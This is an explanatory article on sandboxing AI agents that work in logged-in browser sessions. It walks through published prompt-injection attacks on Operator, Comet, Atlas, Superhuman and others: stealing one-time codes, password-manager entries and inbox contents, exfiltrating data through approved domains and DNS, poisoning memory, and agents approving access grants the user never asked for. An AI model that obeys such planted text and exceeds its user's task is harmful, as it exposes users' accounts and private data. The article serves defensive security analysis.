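# Sandboxes for AI agents that operate logged-in accounts

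## How an agent uses logged-in accounts

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software as a person would, through a screen, mouse and keyboard, or through a browser. Companies want such agents partly because much of their software offers no convenient way for another program to connect to it. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026), which announces a browser extension that lets Claude models click and type in a user's own browser, gives internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals as examples. Most software of this kind requires a login, as do mail, banking, shared documents and code, so an agent that can't get past the login page can do little of the work people want to give it. The easy solution is to let the agent work where somebody has already signed in.

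Anyone who can get text in front of the agent, for instance by sending an email, may be able to steer it and then use any account it can use. The standard precaution for software that nobody fully trusts is to run it in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs, networks and services it can reach. Sandboxes were developed mostly to protect computers. For these agents, the main things to protect are the accounts, and people disagree about where the sandbox's boundaries should be.

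### The agent cycle

A model takes in text and images and puts out text, so a separate program, run by the developer, carries out its actions on the computer. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who build on Claude, uses the example of a user who wants a picture of a cat saved to the desktop. The developer's program sends the model this request along with a set of 17 possible actions, such as taking a screenshot, clicking, typing and scrolling. Partway through the task, the model might reply with a left click at a point 512 pixels across and 742 down, followed by a request for a new screenshot. The program makes the click, captures the screen and sends the picture back, and the model picks the next action. This continues until the model replies with text and no action, or until the program reaches its limit on the number of rounds.

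Other developers' versions differ in the details. Google's *Computer use* describes the same loop for its Gemini models, except that a separate safety system may label a proposed action as allowed, blocked or in need of the user's confirmation. The tool in Anthropic's *Browser use tool* can give the model a text list of the page instead of a screenshot. Every link and button in the list has a tag, so the model can ask for a click on "ref_2" without locating anything in a picture. OpenAI also supports screenshots and page text, but for its GPT-6 Astra model it recommends having the model write a short script, which can contain many mouse and keyboard actions.

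The developer's program carries out every action, so it is the natural place for a check. It can block a click or hold it until a person approves. Claude can send several actions in one reply, enough to complete a multistep operation, so Anthropic tells developers who ask for human confirmation to put the check before each action.

Every screenshot and page goes into the model's input alongside the user's instructions. On the open web or in an inbox, strangers wrote much of that content.

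### What being signed in means

Browsers and websites communicate through HTTP, a protocol in which the server by default handles each request independently of earlier ones. So that users don't have to enter a password with every request, the server sends the browser a cookie once it has accepted the password. A cookie is a short string that the browser stores and returns with later requests to the same site. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), the current draft of the internet standard on the subject, gives the example of a cookie named SID with the value 31d4d96e407aad42. The value has no meaning by itself, so the server looks it up in its own records to find which user's session it belongs to. A session is the period in which the service treats that browser as signed in.

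NIST's *Session Management*, part of the identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, bases the continuity of a session on possession of a secret that the service issues at login, and names browser cookies as the main way of doing this. A session cookie is thus a credential, like a password or a key, because it proves to a service who is making a request. If a thief copies an ordinary session cookie to another computer, the server will usually accept it there, and Bingler and colleagues note that encrypting and signing the cookie's contents does not prevent this.

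To guard against that kind of theft, NIST recommends marking session cookies so that scripts on a page can't read them. It also describes newer schemes in which the browser must also prove cryptographically that it holds the session's secret. These defences don't stop an attacker who controls the browser itself, because that attacker can act as the user without ever handling the cookie. When an agent clicks "Send" in a webmail tab, for example, the browser attaches the cookie just as it would if the user had clicked.

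NIST calls for limits on a session's total length and on inactivity. When either limit is reached, the user has to authenticate again, which NIST says is meant to confirm that the person is still there. But an agent's clicks count as activity and reset the inactivity clock, so a session can stay open with nobody at the keyboard until it reaches the overall limit.

The Microsoft study *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) examined OpenAI's Operator and several other agents. It concluded that the systems receiving an agent's actions can't reliably tell them from the user's. It treats agents as typically working inside the user's trusted session, with its authenticated cookies and no fresh login between tasks.

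Agents get access to logged-in accounts in several ways. Claude in Chrome uses the user's existing logins. OpenClaw, another agent program, can use a separate browser profile reserved for the agent or attach to the user's own signed-in Chrome. A developer can also include a username and password in the model's instructions. Anthropic explains how to do this and warns that having the model work in applications that require a login raises the risk of harm from prompt injection.

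### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it and written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* calls it the biggest risk facing AI tools that use a browser. In the company's example, a user asks the agent to draft replies to some emails, and one of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's other emails to the attacker. The Record, a computer security news site, describes a CV with an invisible instruction for the screening system to approve the applicant for interview.

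A model that works from screenshots reads whatever the screen shows, so an attacker can put the instruction in an image, a banner or a tooltip rather than as text in the page's code. Jones and colleagues point out that this gets past defences that inspect only the raw text of a page.

SQL injection, an older attack on websites, helps explain why the problem is so hard to fix. An attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written site pastes it into a command of its own. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never runs the contents as a command. Language models have no equally firm separation. They receive the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of the page as one long sequence of tokens (fragments of words or images), and compute what should come next.

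Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made this argument in December 2025. Inside the model there is only ever the "next token", as a post quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* puts it, so it may never be possible to stop prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. Developers try to separate instructions from data by marking which parts of the input are data, training models to give real instructions priority, and running detectors over incoming pages. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes all of these as attempts to add that distinction to a technology that does not make it.

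That argument is about guarantees and doesn't establish how often attacks work. A model can learn to ignore nearly all injected instructions without a hard boundary between instructions and data, and Anthropic reports that its newer models resist far more of them than its older ones. But Anthropic still tells developers in its documentation that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in content, even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

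### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

The NCSC prefers people to think of the hijacked model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The original deputy was a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Hardy describes the case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which is about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s.

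Tymshare's customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in a system directory called SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One day a customer named the billing file to receive the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked whether the compiler could write to that file. It could, and the billing information was lost.

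The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was first written. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. The customer supplied only a file name. The power to overwrite the file was ambient authority, which is power that a program can use just because of where it runs, without presenting a permission for the particular act.

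Tymshare first patched the system so that the compiler could declare which of its two authorities it was acting under, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a thing and authorise its use. Under that scheme, a customer has to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without a capability for the billing file cannot direct the compiler to it.

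Cookies are also ambient authority, as Bingler and colleagues state. A request's address specifies its target and the cookie supplies the permission, but the two can come from different people. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site, such as the visitor's bank. The browser may attach the bank's cookie automatically, so the bank receives what looks like an order from its customer. Websites can defend against this fairly well by marking cookies so that browsers leave them off requests that other sites start, and by requiring each form to include a secret that an outside page doesn't know. These defences do little against a hijacked agent, because the agent opens the bank's real page and presses the button there.

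An agent signed in to six services is in a worse position than the compiler was, because it holds the authority of six accounts and can't be sure whose instructions it is following. The Record, in its account of the NCSC's advice, notes that the usual remedies for confused deputies don't carry over to language models. This uncertainty is presumably the reason, since the compiler could have correctly declared which authority to use if it had been given a way to do so. The person who sets up the agent's computer still decides how much authority is available on it.

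### Kinds of sandbox

The main kinds differ in what they share with the host, the real computer underneath.

A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and network, which separates it from the other programs on the machine. But containers normally share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware, and a flaw in the kernel may let an attacker escape the container. Anthropic's sample setup for developers is a container with a small Linux desktop, including the Firefox browser and the LibreOffice office programs.

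A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own operating system and kernel. The hypervisor, the software that creates VMs and divides the hardware among them, separates each VM from the host and from other VMs. An attacker who controls everything inside a VM still needs a flaw in the hypervisor or the devices it simulates to reach the host or another VM. A microVM is a VM with most of the simulated devices removed. It provides the same separation as a full VM, but it starts faster and has fewer devices to attack, which makes it practical to create a new one for each task and delete it afterwards.

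Any of these can come with egress control, which limits where the software inside may send data, often to a list of allowed destinations. Agent Sandbox is a project that runs such environments on Kubernetes, a container-management system. Its documentation, *Computer Use*, describes giving each agent its own desktop or browser and using network rules to restrict what the agent can access.

Browsers also separate websites from each other. A web address's origin is its scheme, host name and port, and the same-origin policy stops a script from one origin from reading data from another. A script on a news site therefore can't read the mail open in the next tab. But the policy applies to scripts, so it doesn't stop an agent from reading one tab and typing into another.

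### Protecting the host and protecting the accounts

Google advises developers to run an agent in a sandboxed virtual machine (VM) or container, to isolate it from the host and limit its potential impact. Suppose a user sets up a new VM for an agent and signs in to mail, a code repository and the payroll system inside it. An email arrives with a hidden instruction, and the agent forwards the inbox to a stranger. The VM has still isolated the agent from the user's laptop, and the files there are as safe as before. But the mail is on the provider's servers, and the agent can reach it from inside the VM using the cookie stored there.

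A sandbox protects the host from the agent, but does not by itself protect the accounts signed in inside it. Egress control doesn't fully protect them either, because an agent that handles mail must be able to connect to the mail service, which will deliver to anyone. The risk to the accounts depends on the agent's reach, which is everything it could read or change if it were hijacked. Many security writers call this the blast radius. It is especially wide on a shared credentialed VM, a single virtual machine that has several accounts signed in and serves many tasks, agents or users.

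There are four main views on how to give an agent access:

- Let it use one signed-in computer, and rely on training, automatic checks and human approval to stop it from obeying the wrong person.
- Seal the machine, so that the agent works away from its owner's systems and can send data to few places or none.
- Keep the accounts apart, so that an agent hijacked while working in one can't use the others.
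- Give the agent limited credentials of its own, which permit only certain actions and which the owner can revoke.

An organisation may hold more than one of these views. Anthropic, for example, sells a browser extension that works inside the user's existing logins. It also recommends that developers whose agents can't avoid a logged-in session use a dedicated account with few privileges and have a person confirm any action that changes the account.

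## How one hijacked session reaches every account on a shared machine

Operator was an OpenAI agent that worked in a browser on OpenAI's own servers. In one demonstration, a security researcher gave it the address of an issue on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. An issue is a post that reports a bug or asks for a change, and on most projects a stranger can open one. This issue contained planted instructions, and Operator followed them to the settings page of Hacker News, a discussion site where the researcher had signed in with a test account. It copied the account's private email address and typed it into the attacker's page.

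Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* is the researcher's own account of the attack. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) use the same case in *CELLMATE* to explain why browser agents are hard to sandbox.

### From the page to the accounts

The theft took four steps. Operator read a planted instruction, opened another site where the user was signed in, read something there, and sent it out. At the third step, an attacker can also have the agent change something, such as a setting or a password. A browser agent needs all of these abilities, because much office work consists of reading a request, looking something up in one account, and entering it somewhere else.

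OpenAI had put checks on the later steps. Operator asked the user to watch it work on some sites, asked for confirmation in the chat before some actions, and sometimes paused and showed a warning when it moved between websites. Pressing a "Submit" button often triggered one of these checks, but typing text rarely did. The researcher therefore built a page that sent text to its server as it was typed, with no button to press. The same method got an address and phone number out of Booking.com and also worked on The Guardian's site. It stopped working about two weeks after the researcher reported it to OpenAI.

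Attempts to change things in an account mostly failed because Operator asked before pressing an "Update" button. The exception came early in the tests, when it changed the user's GitHub status message without asking.

Operator's browser ran on OpenAI's servers, so it could not reach the files on the researcher's own computer. That isolation did not protect the Hacker News account, because its session was in the same browser as the attacker's page.

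Forbidding one step doesn't reliably break the chain, because a browser offers so many ways to reach a given page that nobody can list and block them all. Meng and colleagues barred an agent built with browser-use, an open-source framework, from going directly to Hacker News, but it could still search for the site on DuckDuckGo and click the result. Their own system therefore checks the requests a browser sends rather than the clicks.

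Blocking outgoing data is also difficult, because it can leave through addresses that the defender trusts. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, describes an attack on Superhuman's AI mail assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one planted email made the assistant send content from dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones, to the attacker's Google Form. The product's rules allowed it to load images from docs.google.com. Google Forms uses the same domain and saves data included in such a request. Superhuman has since fixed the fault.

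### Why the same-origin policy does not stop it

The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but a hijacked agent can carry data between sites without one, by reading the first page and typing into the second. Browsers have always let people copy text from one site to another, and they cannot distinguish a person doing this from a program under an attacker's influence. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in terms of data flows. The policy is meant to stop automated transfers between sites while allowing those a user makes by hand, and an agent makes automated transfers through the route meant for manual ones.

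Planted text can also expose private data from an account the agent visited earlier. An agentic browser keeps a history of what the user asked and what the agent saw, so that the model has context for its next action. Wang and colleagues had agents do an ordinary task on a page with private information, such as a bank, pharmacy or mail page, and then another on a page from a different origin, such as a GitHub issue or a Reddit thread. On the second page, the researchers had planted an instruction to write out the earlier information. All five browsers they tested, including Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, leaked data in a substantial share of runs. Leaving the bank's site before opening Reddit may therefore give a user little protection if the agent continues with the same history.

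When the researchers removed the planted instruction from this sequence, the leaks stopped. But they also found a leak that needed no attacker. They put a private page inside a frame on a public one and asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise everything on the page and write the summary in a text box. It copied the private data into the public page every time. The test is somewhat contrived, since the user asked for a summary of everything visible, but a script on the public page could not have read the frame at all.

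Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, used a similar frame in a full attack on Atlas. The attacker's page displayed a sensitive page from another origin, and when the user asked for a summary, the agent entered the sensitive content in a form that automatically submitted it to the attacker. This attack works only if the sensitive site allows other sites to frame it and has permissive cookie settings, so it would fail against a well-configured bank site. The attack on Operator did not require either condition.

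Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined seven products in early 2026 and found that the agents had very different amounts of access. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet all met the conditions for a cross-origin attack if an injection succeeded. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents less access, which made them safer but less useful. The researchers conclude that in the more powerful products, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

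Companies deliberately build powerful agents. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that Atlas's agent works in the user's own browser, "using the same space, context, and data", and acknowledges that this makes it a more valuable target.

### Four trust zones and four kinds of violation

In January 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits published *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, based on its audit of several agentic browsers. The paper divides the system into four trust zones, and data should not move between them without a check. The chat context holds the conversation and the agent's working state. Third-party servers run the model. Browsing origins are the websites the user visits, each with its own private data. The external network is the rest of the internet, including the attacker's site.

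The firm then sorts the harmful movements of data into four kinds:

| Kind of violation | What moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Untrusted content enters the chat context | The agent reads a web page or a PDF |
| Context in | Private data from a site enters the chat context | The agent opens the user's mail |
| Reverse context in | Data from the chat context changes a site or the browser's state | The agent logs the user in somewhere |
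| Context out | Data from the chat context goes into an outside request | The agent opens an address that contains the data |

Injection alone can make an agent give false answers. Trail of Bits got one to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. If the agent can also send data out, the attacker can steal the conversation. If it can bring private data in as well, the attacker can reach the user's accounts. The browsers in the audits made this easy because they automatically reused the user's cookies for requests that the agent started. The Operator attack combined all three kinds of violation.

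"Reverse context in" can let an attacker sign the user in to an account the attacker owns. Trail of Bits made a page that did this by leading the agent to open a login link. A user who didn't notice might then enter private information in that account.

Another of the firm's attacks stayed within one website. The researchers sent an Instagram user a direct message containing an instruction for the agent. When the user asked the agent to summarise the page or the latest message, it collected contact names or snippets of other messages and sent them out. As with Superhuman, the instruction arrived in the same account that held the targeted data, so isolating Instagram would have protected the user's other accounts but would not have prevented this theft.

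Restrictions on the agent's outgoing requests often failed too. In one case the agent could contact only approved domains, so the researchers had it look up a nonexistent subdomain of an approved domain, with the stolen data in the subdomain's name. Anyone able to watch unencrypted DNS lookups could then read the data.

Trail of Bits doesn't name the products because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure, so outsiders can't check whether anyone has fixed them. The firm mainly proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents by restricting an agent's requests based on the origins it has read from.

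New cases keep appearing. In June 2026, SecurityWeek's *‘BioShocking’ Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Stealing Credentials* reported that the security firm LayerX had tricked six AI browsers into taking login data from a signed-in GitHub repository. It also reported that OpenAI then patched its browser, Anthropic's patch failed, and Perplexity ignored LayerX's report.

### Accounts that open other accounts

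So far the attacker has reached accounts that were already open. Some accounts can be used to open more.

#### Mailboxes

Fowler points out in *Agentic Email* that many services send password resets by email. Someone who controls a mailbox can request a reset from one of these services and use the link it sends. They can also read the one-time codes that services email to verify an account's owner.

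In July 2025, Brave, whose browser competes with Perplexity's Comet, demonstrated this kind of attack. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a Reddit comment with instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag. When a user opened the post in Comet and pressed the button to summarise the page, Comet looked up the user's email address in the Perplexity account settings and started a new login to Perplexity, which sent a one-time code. Without any further action from the user, Comet then read the code in the user's open Gmail and posted both the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment. The attacker could use them to take over the Perplexity account.

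Perplexity made an initial fix two days after Brave's report, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. By 13 August the vulnerability appeared to be fixed. Brave published its findings a week later, but further testing showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this type of attack.

The route was still open in other products in 2026. In August, SecurityWeek reported on demonstrations against Claude by Zenity, an AI agent security company. An attacker could start a sign-in or password reset at Slack or X and have the agent watch Gmail for the code, which was enough to take over both accounts. The attacker could also copy the inbox and share every file in the user's Google Drive with an outside account. Zenity had reported its findings in December 2025 and January 2026 to Anthropic, which classed them as "informative". *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* (Fadilpašić,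 2026) describes a similar problem in another agent, Manus, where researchers found a way around its guardrails.

Limiting which accounts an agent is signed in to may not stop these attacks from reaching the others. Even if a user keeps the agent out of Slack, an attacker can still get into Slack through the mailbox. A service can prevent this by requiring an authenticator app or a hardware key on a separate device, because the code or signature never passes through the mail.

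#### Password managers

A password manager keeps all of a user's passwords in one encrypted vault and fills them in on request. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* tested Comet with the browser extension of 1Password, which had announced a partnership with Perplexity in September 2025. The user received a calendar invitation with an attacker's instructions near the bottom of the description and asked Comet to deal with the meeting. Comet went to the 1Password website, opened an entry, revealed the password and sent it to the attacker. It then returned to the calendar and reported that the task was done.

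In the configuration Zenity tested, the 1Password extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours. While unlocked, it automatically signed the browser in to the 1Password website, so Comet didn't have to break the vault's encryption.

In a longer version of the attack, Comet changed the 1Password account's password to one the attacker had chosen. It then sent the attacker the account's email address and Secret Key, which 1Password also requires to sign in on a new device. With these, the attacker could take over the account. Multi-factor authentication would have kept the attacker from logging in afterwards, but it wouldn't have stopped Comet from reading entries in a vault that was already open.

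1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability. Hall and Sen (2026) note in the company's response, *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, that the extension fills a password only on the sites saved for it, handles one item at a time and can't export the whole vault. An agent can't use the extension while it is locked. Despite these limits, an agent signed in to the 1Password website can open one entry after another, and an attacker who takes over the account no longer needs the extension.

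By February 2026, 1Password had added options to turn off automatic sign-in and to require confirmation before the extension fills in a login. Perplexity had improved its detection of injected instructions, made Comet ask more often before sensitive actions, and let users block the agent from chosen sites. Zenity thought site blocking was the strongest of these changes, because it works regardless of what the agent has read, and it would have prevented the whole attack. But users have to set it up site by site, and 1Password's two new protections were also off by default.

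#### Single sign-on and access grants

Many companies use single sign-on, in which one identity provider, often the company's Google or Microsoft login, confirms an employee's identity to other services. An agent whose browser is signed in to the provider can often open those services with a click, even if nobody has ever used them on that machine. In that case, the agent can reach more accounts than the signed-in tabs show. But single sign-on also lets administrators control sensitive changes centrally. Zenity notes that it would have prevented the 1Password account's password from being changed without an administrator's approval.

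An attacker can also get into an account through the screen where a service asks whether to give another application access. The service relies on the owner to click "Approve", but an agent in the owner's session can click it too. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested this with agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about billing exports. A note on the page suggested that the work was held up until someone cleared an access review, and linked to the approval screen. The agents approved the request, although the user's task had never mentioned it. In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to finish any pending setup, and the page supplied an outside address to which the service would send future billing events.

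Without a defence, the unauthorised action succeeded in all 73 attack runs, but no agent attempted it when a harmless note replaced the attack. However, Hossen built the test service, which required no fresh login or outside confirmation before the approval. A service that required either would be harder to attack this way. In at least one run, the agent told the user that it had approved the access, as if this were progress on the task, so an attentive user could have noticed and revoked it.

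### Hijacks that outlast the task

Approved access grants, shared Drive folders and changed passwords stay in effect after the agent's session ends. Closing the browser or deleting the virtual machine doesn't undo them, because the changes were made at the service, and the owner has to find them there.

A hijack can also carry over into the agent's later work. Some agents have a memory, a set of notes that the software saves and adds to the model's input in future conversations. Olejnik describes an attack on ChatGPT's memory that uses cross-site request forgery. A malicious page sends a background request with the user's session cookies and plants a hidden instruction in the memory. Every later chat, on any device, loads the instruction until the user finds the note and deletes it. Olejnik considers the danger greater in Atlas, because its users are usually signed in already. By July 2026,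 poisoned memory was one of four attacks on agents that different research teams had published in ten days, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI agent security*.

Files can do the same. If a hijacked agent saves planted text in a project folder, an agent that opens the folder a week later will read it. By then the text looks like the user's own material, and the page it came from may no longer exist.

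### Three senses of "shared"

A machine can be shared between accounts, between tasks, or between agents or users. Each kind of sharing exposes the accounts in a different way.

The accounts an attacker can reach during a hijacked task depend on which ones the agent has open together. If mail, code and payroll are open in one browser, text planted in an email can send the agent to payroll. The attacks on Operator and Comet both relied on this kind of sharing.

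Sharing between tasks happens when one task leaves something behind for the next. Operator kept session cookies between tasks, so a user who had signed in to a site for an earlier task was still signed in when the agent later read a stranger's post. Using a new virtual machine for every task removes leftover cookies and files, but it doesn't clear a memory that the AI company stores with the user's account or an access grant recorded at another service.

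When agents or users share a machine, one agent's mistake can harm someone else. Suppose a company runs two agents on a machine, one that reads support tickets from the public and one that pays invoices. Programs that run under the same operating-system user can normally read each other's files, including those where the browser keeps its cookies. A malicious ticket that hijacks the support agent might therefore give an attacker access to the finance account, even though the finance agent never read the ticket. If several employees share the machine, a ticket that one of them handles could expose another's mail.

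There is less direct evidence for this last danger. The attacks on Operator, Comet and Atlas each involved a single user's agent. An agent that can only click and type inside its own browser also shouldn't be able to open another agent's cookie files. It would need a terminal, file system access or a flaw in the browser. Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers run versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security patches. An attacker who has steered the agent to a page could therefore use a known flaw to take over the browser too.

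A machine may be shared in only one of these ways. For example, a fresh virtual machine that is signed in to ten accounts and deleted after an hour is shared between accounts but not between tasks. A machine that handles only mail, with a single account, and runs for six months is shared between tasks.

### An illustrative calculation

In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) argues that even a 1% vulnerability rate is unacceptable when an agent has the user's full access to banking, email and company systems. Vardanyan founded FillApp, which runs its own browser agent and favours specialised tools with limits set in code. Whether a given rate is tolerable depends partly on how many accounts each hijack exposes. An example with invented numbers helps show how much this matters.

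Suppose an agent manages ten accounts and carries out 1,000 tasks, 100 for each account. The agent has a 0.1% chance of being hijacked during each task, and a hijack exposes every account the agent can use.

On a shared machine, the chance of at least one hijack is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. A single hijack exposes all ten accounts, so the expected number exposed is 0.63 × 10, or 6.3.

If each account has a separate compartment, where the agent can use only that account, each compartment's chance of a hijack is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, and the expected number of exposed accounts falls to 0.95.

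Finally, suppose the mail account can reset the passwords of the other nine. Each of those nine is now safe only if no hijack occurs during its own 100 tasks or the 100 mail tasks. The risk to each is 1 − 0.999^200, or 18%. The expected number of compromised accounts is nine times 18% plus the mail account's own 9.5%, or about 1.7.

| Arrangement | Chance of exposing at least one account | Chance of exposing all ten | Expected number exposed |
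|---|---|---|---|
| One shared machine | 63% | 63% | 6.3 |
| Ten compartments | 63% | About 6 in 100 billion | 0.95 |
| Ten compartments, with mail able to reset the rest | 63% | 9.5% | 1.7 |

Separation reduces how much goes wrong at once, but it doesn't make a hijack less likely. The agent still reads the same pages and obeys the same proportion of planted instructions, so the chance that something goes wrong is 63% in every row. Password resets by email undo much of the benefit, especially by bringing back a serious chance of losing everything.

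Separation also can't make up for a very unreliable agent. At Vardanyan's hijack rate of 1% per task, a hijack on the shared machine is almost certain over 1,000 tasks. With ten compartments that can't reset one another, the expected number of exposed accounts is 6.3, the same as on the shared machine at 0.1% per task.

All of this assumes that one hijack doesn't change the chance of another. In real attacks it does, because the same model runs in all ten compartments, and an attacker who finds wording that works on it can send that wording to every inbox and post it on every site the agent is likely to visit. In the extreme case, there is a 0.1% chance that such wording turns up, and it then succeeds in every task, so the chance of losing all ten accounts is 0.1% with or without separation. Planted notes in a shared memory or folder can also spread a hijack between compartments. An owner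 who notices the first hijack and stops the agent makes further hijacks less likely.

The calculation also gives each task the same risk, which probably makes the compartments look more protective than they are. Strangers can write to a mailbox whenever they like, while a payroll system mostly contains text from the company's own staff. Suppose instead that each of the 100 mail tasks has a 1% chance of a hijack and the other 900 tasks have no risk. The expected number of hijacks is still one, and the chance of losing the mail account is 63%. If the mail account can be used to reset the other nine, the expected number of exposed accounts is 6.3, the same as on the shared machine, and if it can't, the number is 0.63.

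## The case for one signed-in computer guarded by training and approval

Companies that sell agents with broad access accept that a single hijack can expose a great deal. They argue that an agent without that access isn't very useful, so it is better to make hijacks rare and stop harmful actions before the agent takes them.

### Reasons for broad access

An agent's usefulness depends on what it can reach. Sorting out a missing delivery may take the order confirmation in the user's mail, the shop's website and the card statement, and an agent that can't open one of these has to hand the job back. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) argues that people who don't use agents give up more as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service. Such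 access is now routine there, and Anthropic reports that it has made its developers more productive. The article also argues for hard limits around the agent, so Anthropic shares this view's premise but doesn't think supervision is enough.

Working through the screen also lets an agent use software that has no connector (an interface built for other programs). According to its documentation, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can use Chrome to operate Google Docs, Gmail, Notion and any other app the user is logged in to, without a connector. The argument is weaker where a connector exists, and OpenAI tells its users to prefer one when it can do the task directly.

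For office work, Google Cloud adds that the browser already "holds the context of an employee's workday", such as open documents and shared tabs. Employees signed in to Chrome are already subject to their employer's access rules. But employers usually write those rules for people, and an agent in the employee's session can do whatever the rules allow the employee to do.

Finally, people already give assistants and bookkeepers this kind of access. OpenAI wants users to be able to trust an agent with their browser as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". But employers also limit what trusted staff can do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the company's systems cap refunds and flag suspicious emails. Copies of one model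 are also more likely than a group of human assistants to all fall for the same trick.

### Signed-in agents in 2026

OpenAI's current product, ChatGPT Work, replaced ChatGPT agent, the successor to Operator. Its browser runs on a separate computer in the cloud. In July 2026, OpenAI still limited this browser to public sites that needed no login or payment. By August it could sign in, according to the technology news site Notebookcheck.

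According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent stops at a login page and, after a second model checks the request for signs of phishing, shows the user a secure form. The username and password go straight to the remote browser, so the agent's model never sees them, and ChatGPT doesn't store them. The session stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. This protects the password well, but a hijacked agent can still use the account while the session is open. The cloud browser starts with none of the logins on the user's own device and gains access to accounts only as the user signs in to them.

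OpenAI knows that giving an agent access to a mailbox is dangerous. The help page for its earlier product, *ChatGPT agent*, gives the example of a user who asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner based on their calendar and recent emails. In the example, a malicious comment on a web page directs the agent to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to another site.

Google's agent can start with much more access. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that the agent works in the user's own browser and can use every site where the user is signed in. Gemini Spark, another Google agent, can use the same browser or switch to a remote one if the user's computer is off. If a task reaches a login page in the remote browser, Spark waits for the user to sign in.

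Perplexity sells both a cloud agent and one that runs on the user's machine. Perplexity's *What is Computer?* describes the cloud agent, which works in an isolated sandbox but connects to accounts such as Gmail, Outlook, GitHub and Slack. It keeps a memory across sessions and can act on a schedule while the user is away. AppleInsider's *Personal Computer from Perplexity can make a Mac an always-on AI operator* describes Personal Computer, released in April 2026, which adds access to a Mac's files and to apps like Mail and Messages. The user must approve sensitive actions, and AlternativeTo's *Perplexity launches Personal Computer* also mentions a log of every action and a kill switch.

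OpenClaw uses a separate browser profile by default. *Browser profiles* describes two ways to connect it to the user's real Chrome instead. With one, Chrome shows a prompt the first time OpenClaw attaches, so somebody has to be at the computer. The other uses a browser extension and skips that prompt. OpenClaw recommends the extension for users who are away and giving instructions by phone, so the setup for absent users has one fewer check.

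### Training, detection and confirmation

All these companies try to stop the model from obeying planted text. OpenAI trains a second model to attack its browser agent. The attacker writes an injection, tests it in a simulator that returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises it several times. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that worked. In one of the attacks it found, a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation. OpenAI can search for attacks using information that outsiders lack, including the agent's hidden reasoning, but it still doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

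Google also trains Gemini on known attacks. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two further checks. A classifier looks for injections on every page the agent sees, and a separate model called the User Alignment Critic blocks actions that don't serve the user's request. The critic sees only a description of each proposed action, not the web page, so text planted on the page can't reach it directly.

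OpenAI is less hopeful about filtering what the agent reads. The best injections now resemble scam emails sent to office workers, and recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack disguised as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. It asked the assistant to submit an employee's details to a "compliance validation system" and worked half the time in testing. OpenAI therefore also checks the data the agent sends out. If the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, the system either blocks the transfer or shows the user the data and asks for confirmation.

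In most of these products, the last safeguard is asking the user to confirm an action. OpenAI's cloud browser should ask before payments, bookings or anything else that is hard to reverse. Google asks users to finish financial transactions themselves, and to confirm before the agent sends messages, submits forms or opens sites with sensitive health or financial data. It calls user monitoring the most important protection against risk, but that advice is hard to follow with a product that can keep working after the user has switched off the computer.

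### When human approval works

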